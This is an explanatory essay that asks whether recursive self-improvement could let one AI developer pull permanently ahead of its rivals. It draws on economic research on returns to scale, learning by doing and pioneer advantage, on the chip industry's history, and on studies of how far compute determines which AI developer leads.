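# Would recursive self-improvement break the historical pattern of business returns to scale and compute?

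## What would it mean for self-improving AI to break the pattern?

In most industries, large, experienced firms have an advantage over small or new ones, but the advantage usually has limits. Size brings management problems, competitors copy what works, and skilled staff take their knowledge elsewhere. The leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have so far looked much like leaders in other industries. The firms with the most computing power have mostly been in front, with rivals some months behind. AI may differ because the product can do research. A system that writes code and runs experiments can help build a better system, which can help more with the next one. This is called recursive self-improvement. If the effect is strong enough, a developer with a slightly better system might improve faster than everyone else for that reason alone, and keep extending its lead. Economists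 and AI researchers disagree about whether that would happen.

### Scale, experience and networks

Returns to scale measure how much output grows when all inputs grow together. Suppose a bakery with ten bakers and ten ovens makes 1,000 loaves a day, then doubles all its inputs. If output rises to 2,200 loaves, returns are increasing; at 2,000 they are constant, and at 1,800 diminishing. Diminishing returns to a single input are different. If the bakery doubles only its bakers, twenty people sharing ten ovens will get in each other's way, whatever the returns to scale. Much of the dispute about AI concerns diminishing returns to a single input, because AI could multiply the researchers while the stock of chips stays the same.

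When doubling a whole firm fails to double its output, the usual reason is that larger firms are harder to coordinate. AI might loosen that limit even without improving itself. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents can share information almost instantly, and that firms might grow larger if these agents also coordinate better than people do.

AI developers already benefit from size in a more familiar way. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a business in which training a model has a very large fixed cost, while each later use costs little. It cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing needed to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. That is $130 per customer with a million customers and $1.30 with a hundred million. Having more customers therefore lowers the average cost of supplying the model but does not improve the model itself.

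People often mistake two other advantages for returns to scale. Under learning by doing, costs fall with experience, so a factory's thousandth aircraft costs less than its tenth even if the factory has not grown. Under network effects, a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, as a telephone does. Network effects account for much of the concentration among digital platforms, and *Neural Network Effects*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, examines whether the market for AI models will become concentrated for the same reason. A self-improving AI system's advantage would arise inside the research department, without the need for a long production run or a large number of users.

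### What an AI developer buys

Research departments at AI companies need people, data and computing power, or compute. They use training compute to produce the model that the company eventually releases, experimental compute to test ideas beforehand, and inference compute to run finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, and the other 90% into experiments. It also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models.

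Inference compute used to matter mainly for serving customers. It now also runs AI systems that work as programmers and researchers, so using more of it for customers leaves less for research. Nobody outside the companies knows how much goes to research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it didn't give the starting share.

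AI developers increasingly use compute to generate part of their training data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This works where a computer can check the answer, but in biology checking may still require a laboratory.

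All this spending produces better methods as well as models. The standard measure of this improvement is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If last year's methods needed 300 chips for a month and this year's need 100, efficiency has tripled. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Estimates of recent efficiency gains range from about threefold a year for the main stage of training alone to tenfold a year for the whole process. The range is wide partly because developers have published little about their training compute since 2024.

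Researchers call training compute multiplied by efficiency "effective compute". A developer that triples its efficiency gets roughly what it would have got by tripling its chips. But methods are knowledge, which can spill over to other firms without their paying its full cost. A rival that learns a more efficient method can use it too, whereas it would still have to build its own data centre to match another firm's.

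Researchers have found that AI performance improves predictably as training compute grows, a relationship described by scaling laws. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope on which each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points, and each doubling adds about 4.5. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

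Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on how capability is measured. Going from one unit of compute to ten adds 15 points to the index, and going from ten to a hundred adds only another 15, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues instead define capability as the exponential of the index, and on that scale doubling compute multiplies capability about ninetyfold. The phrase "increasing returns to compute" therefore means little without a stated scale for capability, although their condition for acceleration is the same on both scales.

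The scaling relationship illustrates the old pattern. A leader with twice a follower's effective compute is about 4.5 points ahead, and the gap stays the same if both developers multiply their effective compute at the same rate. At the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues report, roughly threefold a year for efficiency and four- to fivefold for training compute, the follower reaches the leader's present level in about three months. Ordinary growth in compute and efficiency can therefore explain a steady lead of a few months without self-improvement.

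Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. A company that copies the leader's method but has fewer chips may therefore gain less from it than the leader did.

### Rival meanings of recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement predates the term. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects terms from more than two dozen publications since then and finds that most of the terms appeared only once. "Recursive self-improvement" became widely used, but with at least three meanings. Two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper distinguish these meanings in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates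 AI systems.

In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement is any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. METR's note attributes this usage to Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others. By this standard, it began some time ago. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes systems that revise their own outputs, train on data they have generated, or carry out AI research. Similar feedback has long existed in chip design, where better chips power the tools that design the next ones, but nobody concluded from this that one chip designer would gain a permanent lead over the rest.

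A stricter definition of recursive self-improvement requires full automation. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and they say AI is not there yet. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's measurement that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Clark also accepts a looser meaning. In a June 2026 newsletter included in Cunningham's collection, he allows a "prosaic" version in which AI only gives AI companies a compounding speed-up in productivity.

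The third meaning concerns speed. According to METR's note, the researcher Nathan Lambert uses the term only when feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the growth rate keeps rising.

Automating AI research would not necessarily accelerate it, a possibility Good did not address when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from ultraintelligent machines. Suppose a company has no human researchers, and every doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling requires three times as much research as the last, it takes one and a half times as long, so progress slows despite full automation. Progress could also speed up for a while with people still in charge. Anthropic argues that even an AI with poor judgement about research directions would bring compounding acceleration,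 because each person could direct far more work.

For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues drop the disputed term from their technical argument and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Their formal condition multiplies the strengths of the links in the feedback loop. Both ideas are helpful when asking about competition. Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means that AI systems contribute to making more capable ones, and self-sustaining acceleration is one strong form it might take.

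### Three tests of a break

None of these definitions mentions a competitor. Acceleration could sweep a whole industry along, with methods spreading so quickly that every developer speeds up together and the order barely changes. A break in the historical pattern is a claim about at least two firms, and it would have to pass three tests:

1. The capability gap between leader and follower widens without the leader buying more inputs.
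2. The advantage comes from owning the best model, and not from having more compute or staff.
3. Followers do not catch up.

The capability gap in the opening test is how much less the follower's system can do, which differs from how many months behind it is. If progress doubles in speed for both firms, a follower that stays three months behind trails by about 9 points instead of 4.5, so the time lag alone would not show that the gap had doubled. The condition about inputs matters because chips alone can also widen the gap. A leader that goes from twice to four times its rival's effective compute by building data centres also moves from 4.5 points ahead to 9. In practice every developer keeps buying chips, so an observer would have to subtract the effect of those purchases, and the companies publish too little for anyone to do this well.

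The effect of owning the best model is harder to isolate, because a better model also earns money. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which capability brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data that raise capability further. They consider it self-evident that this loop is under way inside AI firms. It can entrench a leader, but a carmaker does much the same when it uses the profits from one plant to build a second. The advantage would be new if a follower with the same chips, the same data and the same number of equally good researchers still fell behind because it lacked the leader's best model. Even then, a developer with the best model might waste much of its lead if its procedures were slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the improving system as the models together with the processes for evaluating, training and deploying their successors,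 with a delay before any gain in capability leads to faster research.

To break the pattern, a self-improving leader would have to keep its rivals from catching up, which the leader of 2023 failed to do. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their analysis that September, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' preferences. OpenAI had improved its models too, but its lead had shrunk, and users could expect its newest model to beat Google's only about 55% of the time. Self-improvement could produce a wider gap that closes in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will probably speed up some parts of model-building and not others, and some parts have little room to improve. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's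 capacity, for example, automation can at most double its speed. The leader reaches such a limit first, then can improve no further while its rivals catch up.

There are three main views on how these tests will turn out. The first is that the leader's advantage will compound. Cunningham and colleagues themselves warn that small gaps in technical skill between developers could grow into large gaps in capability and power. The second is that compute and imitation will preserve the old pattern, because a vastly larger automated workforce would still have to share the same chips for its experiments, and rivals would keep learning from what the leader released. The third is that human researchers are the scarce input. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends. These skills may resist automation longest, and the people who have them can change employers.

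## How have advantages of scale behaved in earlier industries?

Leading firms in earlier industries usually benefited from their size or experience, but these advantages usually ran out before giving them a monopoly. Rivals learned what the leader knew, each improvement took more research than the last, and a large firm that doubled its inputs seldom more than doubled its output. Some industries shrank to a few firms, especially where the cost of staying competitive kept rising. Computer chips are the most useful case because the industry followed all of these patterns and chips were also used to design their successors.

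### Size

The broadest measurements cover the whole American economy. In *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*, Basu and Fernald (1997) compared the growth of each industry's output with the combined growth of its labour, capital and materials. Because better technology also raises output, they focused on input changes that followed economy-wide shifts in demand. They concluded that a typical industry has approximately constant returns. In a 1995 draft, they had described these returns as constant or slightly decreasing, and had found signs of increasing returns only among manufacturers of durable goods.

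The economist Robert Hall had reported increasing returns to scale in American manufacturing. Basu and Fernald (1993), in *Constant Returns and Small Markups in U.S. Manufacturing*, attributed this result to his use of value added, which is output minus purchased materials. When firms charge more than the cost of producing one more unit, subtracting materials at cost understates their contribution to output, and the missing contribution looks like a benefit of scale. Using total output instead, Basu and Fernald found that returns were close to constant.

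Some industries seemed to have returns well below constant, which Basu and Fernald found hard to believe. Their reason follows from an accounting identity:

returns to scale = markup × (1 − profit share)

The markup is price divided by the cost of one more unit, and the profit share is pure profit as a fraction of revenue. A firm with returns to scale of 0.8 and a markup of 1 would have a profit share of 20%. American firms had much lower profit shares. The more likely explanation is that an industry average mixes very different firms.

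Combining data from different industries can also show increasing returns when no firm has them. Suppose 50 workers make 100 units each in one industry and 50 workers make 50 units each in another. If the more productive industry hires ten more people in a boom, total employment rises by 10% and total output by 13%, even though output per worker is unchanged in both industries. Basu and Fernald used this kind of reallocation to explain why their estimates rose when they looked at larger parts of the economy.

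A firm that can copy itself should have roughly constant returns to scale. A company with one good factory can build a second and double its output. If output less than doubles, the company has failed to copy something, usually the attention of its senior managers. But these estimates describe ordinary firms at ordinary sizes, and they are of little use for judging a firm that owns a method its competitors lack.

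### Experience and imitation

A firm that would gain nothing from a second factory might still gain a great deal from running its first one for longer. When a factory starts making a new chip, as much as 90% of its output can be faulty, but with practice the failure rate can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, followed 32 companies that sold DRAM, a standard type of computer memory, through seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from the market price and each company's share of sales, assuming that companies with larger shares earned larger margins. They estimated that costs fell by about 20% each time a company's experience doubled.

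Irwin and Klenow measured a company's experience as its own past output plus a fraction of every other company's. The fraction would be zero if companies learned nothing from each other and one if they shared everything. The estimates averaged about 0.3.

That is enough to shrink a leader's advantage considerably. Suppose a leader has made 300 million chips and each of four rivals has made 100 million. If nothing spilled over, the leader would have three times a rival's experience, and its costs would be about 30% lower. If each chip made by another company counts as 0.3 of a company's own, the leader's experience comes to 420 million chips and a rival's to 280 million, and the cost advantage falls to about 12%. Irwin and Klenow warn that learning inside the firm pushes an industry towards concentration, but a rival in this example gets almost two-thirds of its experience from other companies'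 production.

Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have carried it between employers, or companies may have traded it through joint ventures. It spread between countries as easily as within them, which weakened the case for subsidising domestic producers to keep the benefits at home.

Experience making one generation of memory chips substantially affected the cost of making the next in only two of seven cases. This gave little support to the fear, common in the 1980s, that Japanese firms would use a temporary lead in one generation to dominate all the later ones. When 64K chips replaced 16K chips, seven new companies entered the market and five left. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* suggests part of the reason. It attributes falling costs to deliberate work on a particular production process, and some of what engineers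 learn applies only where they developed it. The case for a runaway AI lead, by contrast, depends on each generation of a system making the next one easier to build.

Firms in other industries also learn from one another. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated two effects that one firm's research has on others. Firms working on similar technology can learn from it, while firms selling similar products may lose customers. The study used patents to identify which firms shared a technology and sales to identify which shared a market. To isolate the effect of research spending, it used changes in tax incentives, which alter that spending for reasons unconnected with a firm's prospects. The benefits of shared knowledge were larger than the losses from competition, and research returned at least twice as much to society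 as to the firm that paid for it.

In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) used data to 2015 to update the earlier estimates and found an even wider gap, with additional research returning 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because the estimated benefit of other firms' technology to a company's market value shrank by two-thirds when they used tax incentives to identify cause and effect.

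Much of the benefit of a leader's research goes to firms in other markets that use similar technology, and neither study shows that the leader's competitors get most of it. Lucking and colleagues also found that research by direct competitors reduced a firm's market value and patent output. Rivals can therefore learn from a leader's research and still be harmed by it.

### Staying in front

By the 1980s, marketing researchers had found considerable evidence that the first firm in a market kept a large share of it, typically around 30%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that this evidence left out pioneers that had failed. The main databases included only surviving firms, and in one of them 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead searched articles and books, many written when the markets were young. In 36 product categories, they identified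 the pioneer (the first firm to sell the product) and the "early leader" (the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow).

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average. Xerox, which many people remember as the inventor of the office copier, started selling copiers nine years after 3M. IBM entered the personal computer market six years after MITS. Golder and Tellis think the early leaders succeeded because they committed large resources to markets that other firms had opened.

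The 47% figure may exaggerate how badly pioneers did, since it counts a brand as a failure if it disappeared. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported the objection that many start-ups disappear because their owners sell them at a profit. Golder and Tellis also chose early leaders that were already winning when the market took off. Their comparison leaves out all the late entrants that never got that far, so it does not show that entering late is safer.

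Leadership can last a long time once a market has settled. Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 were still first in 1983. Most sold products that changed slowly, such as soup, paint and chewing gum. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers had smaller shares and failed more often in categories where later entrants could use newer technology. *First In, First Out?* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) found that strong network effects generally shortened pioneers' survival across 45 office products and consumer durables, although the pattern differed for radical and technologically intensive products.

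For AI, early leaders are probably a better comparison than pioneers. A company with large revenues and the most computing power during a period of rapid growth looks more like IBM in 1981 than MITS in 1975. The high failure rate of pioneers therefore gives its competitors little reason to expect it to fail.

There is also evidence that leading firms have become more dominant. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses American census data from 1982 to 2012. The four largest firms in an average manufacturing industry increased their share of sales from 38% to 43%. In retailing, the share rose from 15% to 30%. Concentration tended to rise most in industries where technology was advancing fastest.

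This is compatible with constant returns to scale. On the superstar account, some firms are more productive to begin with and customers have become quicker to move to them, so their size is a result of their productivity rather than its cause. National figures can also mislead, because a retail chain that opens a shop in a new town increases national concentration while giving local shoppers more choice. Even so, the trend in these decades favoured the leaders, which studies of imitation alone would not have predicted.

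### Harder ideas and dearer factories

The easiest improvements tend to come first, which also limits leaders, whatever their rivals do. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

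The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up that growth, roughly 35% a year, for decades. By the end of the period studied, however, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year.

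Measured in percentages, the chip industry kept a steady pace of progress only by expanding its research enormously. Percentages are the right measure for deciding whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, though one can object that they understate what modern researchers achieve. An early Intel processor had 2,300 transistors, so a doubling added only 2,300, while a doubling today adds billions. Counted in transistors, a researcher today achieves far more than one did in 1971.

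When new ideas get harder to find, the leader slows down, and a follower can often copy a solution for less than it cost to discover. But staying at the front also becomes more expensive, and companies that cannot afford it drop out. In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that process data. Now only three can: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Over the same period, the cost of a leading factory rose from a few billion dollars to around $20 billion. A company needs a very large number of orders to spread that cost, so most of the industry decided to pay someone else to make its chips.

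Memory chip production also became concentrated. Irwin and Klenow counted 32 sellers between 1974 and 1992, and today Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply most of the world's DRAM. Spillovers did not prevent this concentration, but they helped keep the early leaders from benefiting from it, since none of the three surviving firms had made the 4K chips with which the study begins.

### Chips that help to design chips

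In the early 1970s, engineers drew chip layouts largely by hand. That became impossible as transistor counts rose, and software took over much of the work. Engineers now describe what a chip should do, and programs choose the components, place them, route the wires between them and simulate the result. A modern chip can have tens of billions of transistors, and nobody could design one without computers that run on earlier chips.

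Better chips help engineers design the next ones. This feedback loop helped to sustain decades of rapid progress in the chip industry without giving any company a permanent lead. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether self-improving AI would behave like ordinary tools such as chips.

The main reason is that chip makers sold the processors that drove the loop. The company with the fastest processor made its money by selling it to as many customers as possible, including engineers at competing firms. Specialist companies, chiefly Cadence, Synopsys and what is now Siemens EDA, did the same with design software. A chip maker that had fallen behind could therefore still design its next chip with the best computers and software on the market.

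Faster design also removed only one obstacle. Companies still had to develop new materials and manufacturing processes, build factories and find out why real chips failed. Some of that work takes months, however quickly a computer can simulate a circuit. The 18-fold increase in research effort came even as researchers' computers steadily improved, so the loop did not help enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

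The loop gave Intel little protection. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, Intel's processors ran most of the computers that engineers used to design chips, and its factories were the most advanced in the world. Then, because of trouble with a new manufacturing process, chips planned for about 2016 did not reach high volumes until 2019, by which time TSMC had overtaken Intel. Intel's processors could not solve the manufacturing problem, and TSMC could buy them too.

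The loop did concentrate parts of the industry, mostly among suppliers. Three companies dominate the market for chip-design software. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of the leading chips that other companies design. These businesses are expensive to enter, and much of the necessary knowledge comes from experience. Chip design remained far more open, because a designer could buy the software and pay TSMC to make the chips. Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google all compete in chip design without manufacturing their own chips.

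These suppliers have great market power, but they profit by equipping several rivals at once. An AI developer, by contrast, makes the tool and also uses it to compete, so it can use a new model for its own research before selling access to anyone else.

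## How far does compute decide which AI developer leads?

AI developers can all buy chips, just as chip makers could all buy the same design software, but some developers can afford ten times as many chips as others. That difference largely determines which companies can compete for first place, but it poorly predicts which of them will lead in a given month.

### The evidence from 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and skill. They compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it was trained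 on.

Their regression splits each result into four parts:

log-odds of the score = compute + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), a scale that stretches near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The period term captures methods that spread through the field. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", which might be better data, better engineering or a stronger model to learn from. The remainder is specific to one model.

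Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so a model that scored 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times. By the same equation, the methods that everyone shared improved enough between 2023 and the winter of 2024–25 to equal a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Microsoft got as much from its compute as small developers would have got from 60 times the amount, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had only a 2.3-fold advantage over them. Among models from the same company, after allowing for release dates, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

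Despite differences that large, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, because compute varied far more than efficiency did. The best model in the first year of their data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%. The best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The left-hand column below breaks down that improvement. The right-hand column compares two small models that scored about the same, Google's Flan-UL2 and the later Minitron 4B from Nvidia.

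| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model scoring at least 15%, Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounted for more than the entire improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI was generally about twice as efficient as Meta, but that advantage is tiny compared with a 5,000-fold increase in compute. Among the small models, Minitron 4B did slightly better than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, so better methods must account for the whole gain. About half of the gain came from methods that everyone shared and half from the developer's own methods. Some of the developer's half may come from compute that someone else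 used to train a larger model, since a small model can learn from a large one's outputs.

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remained unexplained. The 80–90% figure therefore applies to the best models and describes how they reached their level, not how much of the gap between a leader and its closest rival is due to compute. Rivals at any one time do not differ 5,000-fold in compute. In the regression, having twice as much compute as a rival gives a company an advantage of about 0.24 in log-odds, while the gap between an efficient and an inefficient model from the same company is about 1.3. A company with half as many chips as its rival could easily lead if its model were more efficient.

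The study also cannot show whether any of the leading companies had proprietary techniques that the others lacked. Its estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are close together, at roughly 9 to 13 times the efficiency of small developers, but the margins of error are so wide that none of the three advantages is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The compute figures for large proprietary models are also uncertain. Their developers do not publish them, so Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimates, including about 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for GPT-4.5. That is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released several months later. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too high, it exaggerates the contribution of compute and makes the model look inefficient, which would match the pattern in the table. When Mertens and colleagues excluded these estimates, DeepSeek-V3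 became the best late model and the contribution of compute fell from 2.9 to 1.5, though it was still the largest contribution.

The data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had published how much compute they used to do this. Adding the ten reasoning models that had scores made progress at the frontier look less dependent on training compute. The results also come mainly from one test, although compute accounted for a similar share of frontier performance, about 75%, on a mathematics benchmark. The sample contains fewer independent training runs than models, since 770 of the models on the main leaderboard were versions of 211 base models.

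### Would diminishing returns erase a lead?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the richest developer will not necessarily pull away, even if compute drives the frontier. The paper compares a hypothetical developer whose training spending grows 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. For both, chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms multiply the effect of that computing by 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows almost fourfold a year without any extra spending, while the rich developer's grows 14-fold.

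They measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token in a text. For a model with training compute C, they use the formula

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, because human writing is never perfectly predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor. The rich developer removes most of it early and then has little left to gain, while the meek one keeps improving. With these growth rates, the gap between them develops as follows:

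| Years since both spent $1,000 | Rich developer's spending, as a multiple of the meek developer's | Gap in loss, as a share of the removable loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 45 | 24% |
| 10 | 340,000 | 10% |
| 20 | 110 billion | 1% |

The gap peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks, even though the difference in spending keeps growing. The timing depends heavily on the exponent in the formula. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years.

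This argument assumes that the training objective stays fixed. Both developers train models to predict the same body of human text, so the leader eventually runs out of things to learn and the follower catches up. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether the result holds when models learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because such training changes what a model learns as well as how well it learns. A system trained this way can go beyond anything in human writing. Leading developers already rely on these methods for mathematics and programming, so the assumption is a poor fit for the systems most relevant to self-improvement.

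The argument also assumes that every improvement in algorithms reaches everyone. A leader whose AI systems discovered better methods could keep those methods secret, and the $1,000 developer would then improve more slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, accepts this but argues that convergence would still come eventually as long as some progress continued to spread. That could take too long for a company trying to survive until its next model.

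Fogelson and colleagues' main finding is that the answer depends on how capability is measured. On any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score out of 100, a gap of this kind must eventually close. On a measure without a ceiling, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. They give the example of two software engineers. One hands an AI system a few hours' work at a time and wants it done correctly. Since no model can beat a 100% success rate, a cheap model will one day serve this engineer as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest project the system can manage, so a better model will always be worth having.

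An AI system can be good enough for an engineer with modest tasks but not for one with more ambitious tasks, because small errors matter more in long tasks. If every step must succeed, halving the chance of an error at each step roughly doubles the length of task a system can complete. By a widely used scaling estimate, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, but each further halving roughly doubles the length again.

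The ECI also has no ceiling. At the slope given earlier, a tenfold advantage in effective compute adds about 15 points no matter how capable the models already are, so a follower with a constant tenfold disadvantage stays 15 points behind. On MMLU-Pro, which has a ceiling, the same follower would appear to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence on MMLU-Pro. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models overall, but when the researchers compared models by size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing.

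Even a very small lead can be worth defending if customers care only about which model is best. For example, a government contract awarded to the highest-scoring model pays the same whether that model leads by ten points or by a tenth of a point.

### A tenfold disadvantage

Real competitors to the leaders spend far more than $1,000, but many still spend far less than the leaders do. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute could try to invent better methods, copy the leader's methods or train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Copying and distillation would mainly help it catch up, so it would have to invent better methods to overtake the leader.

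A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can catch up only through improvements that help it more than they help the leader. Epoch AI sees several reasons why inventing better methods would favour the company with more chips. Researchers need compute to test ideas, particularly to see whether they still work in a large model. Better methods also tend to help large training runs most, as the transformer design behind today's language models did. And the richest companies can outbid others for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

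The record of major inventions also suggests that compute helps a developer lead. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But both companies also employed many of the field's best researchers at the time, so it is unclear how much of their success came from chips and how much from talent.

A poor company may also have advantages. A shortage of chips forces its researchers to use them more efficiently, and it can take risks that a rich company would avoid, because a failed experiment in a small training run costs much less than one in a huge run. DeepSeek developed new techniques for running and training models cheaply under these conditions. Epoch AI still thinks it more likely that richer companies will innovate faster, though it says that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could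 change the ranking.

Its overall guess is that copying and distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. The ECI allows a check on this. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points and four months, according to Epoch AI. Eight points corresponds to about 3.4 times as much effective compute. If open-weight developers have a tenth of the leaders' compute, they are making up roughly a factor of three through better methods, copying and distillation. This calculation is rough because most developers' compute budgets are unknown and not all open-weight developers are short of compute.

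### Rich companies that did not lead

Some developers have spent heavily and failed to reach the front. Others have come close with very little. Epoch AI estimates the following amounts of training compute:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.6 |
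| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.4 |

By speculative estimates, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5. If the models had differed only in compute, Grok 4 should have scored about 13 points higher, but it scored 3 points lower. This implies that OpenAI got about 12 times as much out of each unit of compute. The plausible ranges of the two scores overlap, but a 12-fold difference would not be unusual, since compute efficiency can vary 41-fold among one company's models.

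OpenAI may still have relied on compute to beat xAI. The table includes only the compute used to train each model, and OpenAI may also have used a great deal in experiments to find the methods that made GPT-5 efficient. A company's total compute budget might predict its position better than its largest training run does, but Epoch AI says there is too little data on total budgets to check.

The best-known efficient model is DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed investors in American AI companies in January 2025. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the o1 figure is little more than a guess. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. But DeepSeek had the advantage of following OpenAI, which had already shown that reasoning models worked.

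DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched xAI's Grok 4 with less than 1% of its training compute, but it came five months later, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was already almost 7 points ahead of DeepSeek's model. Neither xAI's plentiful compute nor DeepSeek's efficiency guaranteed the lead.

### Who has led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since then, with a typical model staying in the lead for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI.

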